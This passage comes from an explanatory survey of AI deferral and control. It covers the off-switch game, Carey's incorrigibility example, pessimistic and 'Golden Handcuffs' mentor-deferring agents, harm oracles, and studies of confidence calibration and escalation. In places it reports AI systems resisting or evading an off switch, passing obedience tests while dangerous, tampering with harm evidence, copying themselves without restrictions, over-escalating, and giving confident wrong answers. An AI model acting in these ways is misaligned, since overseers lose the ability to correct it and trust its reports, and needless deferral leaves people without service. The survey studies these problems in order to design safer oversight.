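A painkiller pump comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. After major surgery, some patients can press a button to give themselves more morphine. Sha treats the patient as a component that nobody can verify, because the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. If the pump gives 1 mg per press and then ignores the button for ten minutes, the patient can receive only about 6 mg an hour. The pump's fallback is to give nothing, which may leave the patient in pain but prevents further overdose. But patients vary more than brakes do, and a limit that is safe for most may be too high for someone frail or taking other sedatives.

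Prescription renewals are much harder to protect in this way. Withholding the drug is not a safe fallback for the man on metoprolol, and the system cannot reliably detect a pregnancy in the woman on lisinopril. The company could create something like a shield by blocking every lisinopril renewal for a woman who might be pregnant until she answers the question about pregnancy, however confident the AI is. But the blocked request would go to a physician, whom nobody can verify either, so the outcome would again depend on how often physicians are right.

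When an AI agent rewrites a program, the old version can serve as the safe controller. In the original Simplex design, an upgraded component ran alongside the old one, and the system monitored the new component's output but didn't use it until it was stable. If several components changed at once and one change failed, the system could switch back to the old ones. Similarly, a company whose agent has rewritten its payroll program could run both versions for a month, pay people according to the old one and investigate every difference.

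An agent that can only change a copy of a database, with no outside connection, is also easy to make safe, because the company can delete the copy. But many useful tasks require the agent to send emails or make payments, which deleting the copy would not undo. For payments, the company could set a simple rule, such as a limit of \$50 a day to suppliers it already uses, and accept that it might lose that amount. A rule that no email may harm the company is just as easy to state, but no simple program can check it. The company could have a second AI model read each email before it goes out, but that model would be as hard to verify as the agent.

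## Deferring when the goal or the dangers are not fully known

An AI agent that writes a company's emails may slightly misunderstand what the company wants, or it may cause a kind of damage that nobody thought to list. The fifth view is that the agent should sometimes hand control to a person to account for both possibilities. Most of the support for this view comes from proofs about idealised agents.

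### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Suppose an agent has drafted an email to a supplier. There is a 90% chance that sending it would gain the company 10, and a 10% chance that it would reveal a secret and lose the company 50. Sending it at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits for a manager who always judges correctly, the email goes out only if it would benefit the company, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average.

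Waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than acting, whatever the numbers. If $U$ is the value of the action, then

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the average value when the judge picks the better of acting and not acting in each case, and the right side is the average value when the robot must make one choice for all the cases it cannot tell apart. The left side is strictly larger if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For the same reason, a free and perfect medical test cannot make a doctor's decisions worse on average.

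The robot has to treat the person's decision as evidence about $U$. If it expected the person to press the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and it would do better to send the email immediately.

### Judges who make mistakes

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot cannot always trust the person to be rational. Suppose the manager blocks a good email with probability $e$ and lets a bad one through with the same probability. Waiting is then worth

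$$0.9 \times 10\,(1-e) \;-\; 0.1 \times 50\,e \;=\; 9 - 14e,$$

which is more than 4 as long as $e$ is below about 36%. The agent can therefore gain from quite a poor judge, but less so as it becomes more confident:

| Chance that the email is good | Value of sending it | Value of waiting | Waiting pays if the manager's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | $9 - 14e$ | 36% |
| 99% | 9.4 | $9.9 - 10.4e$ | 4.8% |
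| 99.9% | 9.94 | $9.99 - 10.04e$ | 0.5% |

An agent that was completely certain would wait for human review only if the reviewer's judgment were perfect. This follows the same expected-cost rule as deferring to a fallible physician, except that here the agent could prevent the review. An overconfident agent would therefore have a reason to avoid human control when it most needed correction.

Sometimes the agent would be right to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

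Assuming equal error rates is also pessimistic, since people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper models this by having the person allow the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 10$, the manager allows 73% of the good emails but only 0.7% of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth about 6.5, even though she makes the wrong decision 24% of the time.

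If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the chance that the person allows the action, $\pi'$ is how quickly that chance rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is more uncertain and when the person's choices track the action's real value more closely. It is worth less when the robot's best guess is strongly for or against the action and the person often overrules that guess.

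A designer could make the robot defer more by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this makes it less useful. In the paper's simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating its uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn the action's value only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out the value for itself and then decide whether to act.

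Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour may not reveal the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a limit on what a robot can infer from an action that is best under two different goals. Suppose the robot thinks the two goals equally likely. Under the true goal only this action is best, while under the other goal a second action is just as good. Seeing the person take the first action can raise the robot's belief in the true goal to at most two-thirds, however rational the person is.

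### When disobedience helps and when it harms

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person who gives the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot does better on average by inferring their preferences from the orders and acting on those preferences. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

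This result holds only if the robot's model can represent what the person cares about. In the experiments, simulated people chose among 10 actions by weighing the features of each one. Robots whose models lacked some of these features obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but still did better than robots that followed every order.

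The same thing could happen in the renewal service. If the system's model doesn't include pregnancy, a physician who keeps refusing lisinopril to young women will look careless, and the system may learn to give her refusals less weight.

Milli and colleagues therefore think that, for now, robots should err on the side of obedience. They also propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. A good model should almost always contain such preferences. If the robot often finds none, it obeys every later order as well. In the simulations, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

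### A mistake in the goal itself

The off-switch game is part of the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) framework, in which a robot learns a person's goal while trying to achieve it. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such a robot may ignore the off switch if its programmers make a mistake.

In one example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it values the bad outcome at +54. This robot is still uncertain about the goal, but the risky action looks better than shutting down under both versions of the goal it considers, so it ignores the person's instruction to stop. The disaster happens in 5% of cases, which makes the average loss across all cases 2.5, while the most anyone can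 gain from the robot is 2.

If the programmers instead hard-code the switch so that the robot has to stop when told, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot starts the risky one. This plan is worth 1 with a correct robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

But the faulty robot may find a way to act while avoiding every situation where the switch works. Carey considers two ways to discourage this, both of which reward the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correct robot shut down, so the robot does nothing useful. A reward exactly equal to what the robot would lose by shutting down makes it indifferent to the switch, so it will avoid the switch for any small gain.

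Carey also shows how a robot could pass the obedience test and still be dangerous. Suppose its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always performs the bad one. It would still predict the person's orders perfectly, and so pass the test.

These examples do not contradict the original theorem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs were correct and left errors in the model to future work. But the examples do show that an off switch should not depend on those beliefs. Carey wants a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, like the verified controllers engineers use. He also wants the robot to have a slight incentive to keep the module, and thinks a CIRL system could probably provide this, though he does not build one. The combination seems sensible because the module protects against errors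 in the goal, and uncertainty about the goal gives the robot less reason to bypass the module.

### An agent that assumes the worst

An agent can also have the right goal and not know what is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for this situation. It considers many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from any series of actions. The agent gives each model a probability and updates it as evidence arrives. The designer chooses a level of pessimism, $\beta$, and the agent then chooses a policy as follows:

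1. Starting with the most probable world-model, keep adding models until their probabilities total more than $\beta$.
2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward under any of these models.
3. Choose the policy for which this lowest reward is highest.

In symbols, if $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models kept and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, the agent follows

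$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi .$$

Here is an invented example with four models and rewards between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Probability | Reward from the familiar policy | Reward from a new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 25% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 12% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 3% | 0.4 | 0.7 |

An agent that maximised the average reward would choose the new policy, which averages 0.76, while the familiar one averages 0.58. An 80% pessimistic agent would also choose the new policy, because it considers only A and B. A 95% pessimistic agent stays with the familiar policy because it also considers C, and the worst case is then 0 for the new policy and 0.5 for the familiar one.

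Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the mentor and one model of the world at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the next action. For example, if the mentor's reward is 0.9, the agent's worst-case reward is 0.5, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 20% of the time. It always defers if its own worst-case reward is 0.

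### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

In the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, while the chance of deferring falls towards zero. This holds with probability 1 if the true world is among the agent's world-models, the mentor's real policy is among its mentor-models, and actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount. The proof allows for irreversible mistakes and for a world that never repeats itself, but does not show how long the agent will take to reach the mentor's level.

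The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the deletion of a customer database. Let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that matches the real world until event $E$ first happens, and then gives zero reward forever. If the agent starts by giving this model a probability of $w(\mu_E)$, then with probability at least

$$1-\delta, \qquad \text{where } \delta = \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

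the agent will never be the first to cause $E$. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

The proof works because $\mu_E$ is indistinguishable from the real world until someone deletes a database. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it always keeps $\mu_E$, where deletion leads to zero reward, among the models it considers. The agent will therefore choose another action, or defer if every action has a worst case of zero.

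The designers do not have to foresee the danger of database deletion. But the agent's set of models must include every world-model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and checking whether the event has happened must fit within those limits too. The required level of pessimism can also be extreme. If $w(\mu_E)$ is 1 in 100,000 and $\delta$ must be at most 1%, $\beta$ must be at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could choose all the actions at first, which would make the true model more probable before the agent takes over.

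The pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. Both choices have precedents, and Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will eventually choose heads more than half the time.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make an agent cautious. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. It maximises its average expected reward instead of considering the worst case, and a mentor takes over whenever that average falls to −1 or below.

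If the agent thinks there is a probability $p$ of receiving $-L$ forever from now on, its expected reward is at most

$$(1-p) - pL = 1 - (L+1)p.$$

With $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough to hand control to the mentor. With $L = 9$, it takes 20%.

The agent's world-models include every environment that a computer program can simulate, and simpler environments are more probable. Some of these environments give $-L$ after the first occurrence of a particular event. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event $E$. If

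$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes $E$ through its own policy until a mentor has done so. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one has no chance of failure and does not depend on how complex the real world is. But each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required $L$, so an event that takes 10 more bits to describe needs an $L$ about 1,000 times as large.

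If $L$ is larger still, the agent needs more than one precedent. Its own policy can cause the event for the $n$th time only if $n\log^2(n+1)$ exceeds $L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$. So if a mentor once deletes a database without bad consequences, the agent may have to see many more harmless deletions before it deletes a database itself.

The agent also lets mentors take over at random to learn from them. At step $t$ this happens with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the mentor stays in control for longer as time goes on. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent falls noticeably short of its best regular mentor on at most roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps. Cohen and Hutter's agent had only one mentor and no such rate.

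In practice, mentors would be needed often for a long time. If the agent plans for rewards over roughly the next ten steps (a discount factor of 0.9), the paper's schedule puts mentors in control about 19% of the time around the millionth step and about 3% around the billionth. The agent also defers for safety, and the bound on the expected number of these deferrals is proportional to $L$. The bound is about 69,000 steps if $L$ is 999 and the agent initially gives the real world a probability of 1 in 1,000.

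### Learning from a mentor without trial and error

Both agents need to reason about an enormous number of possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) avoids this by assuming that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

Most learning algorithms are designed to reduce their average number of mistakes. An algorithm that makes 100 mistakes in a million steps has a very low average, but one of those mistakes might be fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the overall chance of avoiding it. A system with a 99.9% chance of getting through each day safely has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 days.

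Their agent never finds out how risky its actions are. It can learn only by asking a mentor what to do, and when it does not ask, it can copy what the mentor did in a similar case. Let $x$ be the present situation, $x'$ the earlier one, $m(x)$ the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu(x,a)$ the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. The researchers assume that

$$\big|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))\big| \le c\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

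for some constant $c$, so the added risk from copying is at most proportional to the difference between the situations.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The agent also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn. For example, it is sufficient for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which roughly means that a good learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before working out the policy. Then both the agent's total added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and its rate of asking for help approach zero.

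This is encouraging for systems that handle many similar cases. But in the model, the mentor acts only on information the agent can also see. In the renewal service, two requests might look identical to the AI, yet a physician might refuse one because she has seen a recent kidney test. The AI would then be wrong to treat the two cases as similar.

### Estimating the worst plausible risk

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate check that could block dangerous actions by any AI system. They compare it to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right. Following the most worried member would be safe but would give an implausible theory as much influence as a likely one.

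The researchers instead multiply each theory's probability by the risk of harm it predicts, and choose the theory with the highest product. Given data $D$ and a proposed action in context $x$, this cautious theory is

$$\tilde\tau = \arg\max_\tau \; P(\tau \mid D)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau, D).$$

The check blocks the action if the risk under this theory is too high. For example:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of harm | Product |
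|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 8% | 30% | 2.4% |
| C | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

A system with a 5% risk limit would allow the action if it used the average risk, which is about 4.3%. The check uses the cautious theory, B, under which the risk is 30%, so it blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough independent observations of the same kind, the risk under the cautious theory will be at least as high as the true risk, provided the true theory had some probability from the start. The proof does not show how many observations are enough. In the table, if theory C is true, the real risk is 90%, and the cautious estimate of 30% is far too low. More data would raise the probability of C and eventually correct the estimate, but the system might have to decide before then. Bengio and colleagues also study data that are not independent, where such bounds hold only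 with some probability.

Developers would need data that contain information about harm, though they would not have to define harm exactly. The paper leaves collecting this data to future work. The agent might also interfere with the evidence, for example by finding a way to cause harm that the records show as harmless.

### The limits of caution

No one can run these agents as defined. Golden Handcuffs is uncomputable, and according to Ebtekar and Cohen, the version of pessimism that a computer could run in principle would still be very slow. The two papers contain proofs but no experiments. A practical system would have to approximate the agents, probably with neural networks, and its designers could not assume the guarantees still held. The approximation might not include the true world, which is the kind of error Carey warned about.

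A more basic problem is that the agents avoid only new mistakes. If a physician has already renewed lisinopril for a pregnant woman, the pessimistic agent's guarantee no longer covers that error. The mentor does not have to recognise every danger, since a physician who follows a careful routine may avoid some without knowing about them, but she must choose safely in whatever situation the agent hands her. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this may be difficult when she takes over partway through a series of actions that others chose. The agent might also have built a copy of itself without the restrictions, which the mentor may be unable to stop.

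The agents also cannot distinguish good new events from bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would defer to the mentor even on the first request of a new year, because that event is unprecedented. Golden Handcuffs may also prevent the agent from performing better than any mentor can.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent expects every option to turn out badly. For the man on metoprolol, some models predict harm from renewing his prescription and others predict harm from refusing, so the agent may keep deferring to a physician. If she takes a week to answer, he runs out of tablets. Cohen and Hutter themselves cite a 2003 experiment in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

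### What a designer can use today

The most useful idea is to have a person decide whenever the system is about to take a kind of action it has not taken before, even if its confidence is high. The company with the email agent could apply this to cases such as the first email to a new organisation or the first with a financial attachment.

It is difficult to decide what counts as new. Suppose the company records 20 yes-or-no features of each email. If it asks for a review only when a feature first appears, its staff will review at most 20 emails. If it also asks when two features first appear together, they will review up to 190 more. If it asks about every new combination of features, there are over a million possibilities, and almost every email might need a review. A short list of events that trigger a review will miss dangers that depend on unusual combinations, whereas the idealised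 agents cover every event that is simple enough to describe.

Where a mistake would be serious, the company should also require more than one precedent. A single harmless email with a financial attachment shows very little about the next one. As with the error limits earlier, the company would need 149 such emails, all harmless, to have good evidence that fewer than 2% are harmful.

A designer can approximate the cautious harm estimate by having several models estimate an action's risk and giving weight to a plausible warning, even if the average estimate is low. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. For example, five models trained on the same incomplete medical records may all fail to detect that a patient is pregnant.

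What the system asks the person to do also matters. In the off-switch game, the person approves or rejects a proposal, so she has to recognise a bad one, whereas a mentor chooses the action herself. For an unfamiliar renewal request, the system could show the physician the patient's records and ask what she would do before showing its recommendation. This would take more of her time, but she would not have to spot errors in the AI's recommendation.

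## Whether confidence scores can carry the decision

A runtime monitor can ignore the AI's confidence, but most of the other rules rely on it. If a renewal system is 99.9% confident in a wrong renewal, that renewal will pass almost any threshold a company would set.

Confidence scores can fail in three ways. They may be badly calibrated, so that recommendations scored at 94% are right only 80% of the time. They may rank cases badly, giving wrong recommendations scores as high as right ones. Or they may work in testing but fail after a distribution shift. Poor calibration is mainly a problem for a cost threshold, because an error limit only requires the scores to rank cases well.

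### Wrong probabilities in a useful order

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved math problems in geometric analysis. The model listed 100 problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and assigned each one a probability before trying. The researchers dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. According to its probabilities, the model should have solved about 54 of the other 87, but it solved 9.

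| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The ranking by probability was still informative. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is quite uncertain because there were only nine successes, and several of them used related proofs.

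Recalibration could replace "80–89%" with something like 38%, which would correct the numbers but leave the problems in the same order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. It traces the shortfall to five sources: unpredictable cases, limits of the model, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Rescaling the scores does little for the ranking errors, but extra information can help. In the earlier example, where a score of 94% was too high for patients without a recent blood test, the company could score the two groups separately and have the system renew for patients with a test and refer the rest.

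A company can also gain more by acting on a useful ranking than by showing people the scores. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people visual puzzles along with an AI's probability for each possible answer. The participants got 60.5% right. The result would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had been accepted whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer kept otherwise. The researchers calculated the second figure afterwards from the same responses, so it is only suggestive.

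### Errors made with high confidence

Most of a model's errors can pass a confidence threshold even when its less confident decisions are wrong more often. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that check text for hallucinations, or false claims that an AI has made up. One of them, gpt-6-sol, gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its decisions. Errors were more than three times as common in the other 12%, but sending all of those to a person would still have missed 69% of the errors.

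*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often AI systems got legal cases wrong while rating their confidence at 9 or more out of 10. This happened in 6.7% of all cases for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. These are joint error rates, so with a confidence threshold of 9, all three would exceed the 2% limit in the renewal example.

The share of wrong answers that models give with high confidence depends partly on how researchers grade the answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories stated confidence above 80% in 72% of 167 wrong answers. Under a provisional adjudicated scoring, which counted fewer answers as wrong, the share was about 50%.

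*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found a worse failure on one narrow task, guessing a writer's age from a text. Of six models, two showed no relation between confidence and correctness, and three (Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok) had higher confidence for wrong answers. Deferring those three models' least confident answers would have sent people the cases that the models were more likely to get right.

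*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two models' probabilities scored better than a human tester's. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A company therefore has to test the confidence scores of each model it uses, even if it already knows the model's accuracy.

A model's confidence score also depends on how the company asks for it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. Some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's. It might therefore help to have a model rate each recommendation as if someone else had made it.

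### Why exam scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests encourage overconfident answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40, and 64 on average if it guesses. Developers who choose the higher-scoring model will therefore choose the one that guesses.

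A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Let a correct answer score 1, "I don't know" score 0 and a wrong answer score $-\lambda$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With no penalty, $\lambda$ is 0 and any guess with some chance of being right is worthwhile. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the examiner sets $\lambda/(1+\lambda) = t$, which gives

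$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses would score 64 − 108 = −44, and the one that abstains would still score 60.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one might give partial credit. They propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions for each question. Examiners could then check whether a model declines to answer more often as the threshold rises. The argument shows that current scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in today's models comes from that scoring.

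Some training experiments support the idea. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a model trained with one penalty learns only one threshold. In the earlier example, the man on metoprolol needed a threshold of 70% and the woman who might be pregnant needed 99%, which correspond to penalties of 2.3 and 99. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training one model to follow different targets, and reports that the method largely preserved the model's general abilities.

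### The threshold a model acts on

Even a model with accurate confidence may act at the wrong threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured the two separately in eight language models from four families. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. (In a fifth task, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, every model tested escalated at least 68% of cases.)

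To find each model's threshold, the researchers told it how accurate a simple prediction rule was for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. They fitted a line to how often the model escalated at each stated accuracy, and defined its threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column below shows how many times worse than a review an error would have to be for that threshold to be optimal.

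| Model | Threshold | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No finite cost |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the prediction were certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet stated any costs. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same instructions, its system would take far more risks.

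DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then left out the stated accuracy to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a stated accuracy and with one of 85%, its self-estimate is 85%. This assumes that leaving out the stated accuracy changes only the self-estimate, but it might also make the model more cautious in general.

The models' estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but on particular groups of cases its estimates were up to 38 points too low for loans and up to 27 points too high for Wikipedia comments. Overconfidence didn't always make a model take more risks. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and still escalated most of the time.

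The researchers next told two models that an error cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also tried giving the models more room to reason. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower expected cost:

| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

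Training worked even better. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made the right choice almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training. But the prompts still stated the accuracy. When they didn't, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly about 84% of the time. When an error cost ten times as much as a review, the model usually still chose correctly, because its made-up figure fell below the 90% threshold and it escalated. When an error cost four times as much, the threshold was 75%, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to do the arithmetic, but a company would still have to supply a reliable probability.

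### Confident errors in an eye clinic

In neovascular age-related macular degeneration, leaking blood vessels damage the center of the retina. Patients have regular eye scans, and a specialist decides each time whether to inject a drug or wait. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD* (Rothaus, Grün and colleagues, 2026) compared these decisions with the output of a commercial AI system on 429 past examinations from a German hospital. The AI scored each scan from 0 to 100 for disease activity, without seeing earlier scans, eyesight tests or notes. When the AI and the specialist disagreed, senior specialists reassessed the case without knowing either decision.

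The researchers then calculated what would happen if the AI deferred all examinations with scores from 33 to 64, where the estimated probability of an injection was between 20% and 80%. They left out 17 examinations in which something other than disease activity determined whether the patient received an injection, such as the patient refusing treatment.

| Score | Examinations | Missed injections | Needless injections |
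|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the deferral zone | 323 | 20 | 5 |
| Inside the zone, if the AI had decided | 89 | 14 | 8 |

The AI would have been wrong on 25% of the examinations inside the zone and was wrong on 8% of those outside it, so its scores were useful for ranking the cases. Deferral raised its accuracy from 88.6% to 92.3%. But among the examinations it still decided, it identified only 99 of the 119 that called for an injection, a sensitivity of 83.2%.

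More than half of the errors (25 of 47) were outside the zone. Rothaus and colleagues report a more favourable count, with 36 of 61 errors inside it, but those 61 include errors on examinations that they left out of the deferral analysis.

Poor calibration may not be the cause. The zone begins at a 20% probability of an injection, so a score just below that could be perfectly calibrated and still lead to a missed injection almost one time in five. If a missed injection is nine times as bad as a needless one, the threshold for treatment under Pauker and Kassirer's rule is 10%. The clinic should then at least send patients with a probability between 10% and 20% to a specialist.

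A wider zone would catch some of these errors but not all. In one case, the AI's report left out abnormal material beneath the retina and gave a score of 18. If a system misses a sign of disease, its score may not reflect any uncertainty about the case.

### When deferring more cases makes accuracy worse

Raising a threshold improves accuracy only if the cases it removes are less accurate than those it keeps. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every pair of confidence levels $a < b$,

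$$E[\text{acc} \mid a \le c < b] \;\le\; E[\text{acc} \mid c \ge b].$$

Here $c$ is the confidence and $\text{acc}$ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy of all cases above $a$ is a weighted average of the accuracy between $a$ and $b$ and the accuracy above $b$. Removing the cases between $a$ and $b$ therefore lowers the average only if they were more accurate than the cases above $b$. Doku calls such a range an inversion zone and recommends checking held-out data for these zones before using a threshold.

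There were no inversions in a test on 10,000 hospital stays, where a model assigned patients to types of care. Its accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence ranges to 94% in the highest. Yet a confidence threshold of 0.8 would have let it decide only 3% of cases. Doku also found no inversions in three online shopping and advertising datasets.

A test on film ratings was less successful. The confidence score was the number of ratings the system already had for the viewer or the film, whichever was lower. Doku trained the model on older ratings and tested it on later ones. The table shows its typical error in stars as it declined more of the predictions, with two other confidence measures for comparison:

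| Predictions declined | Number of ratings | Recency of ratings | Disagreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.027 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.017 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.003 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.018 | 1.001 |

When confidence was measured by the number of ratings, the model did worse after declining 25% of predictions than after declining none. Doku attributes this to long records giving high confidence even when the viewer's taste has changed. For new viewers, the main problem was a lack of data, and declining the predictions with the least data reduced the error at every step.

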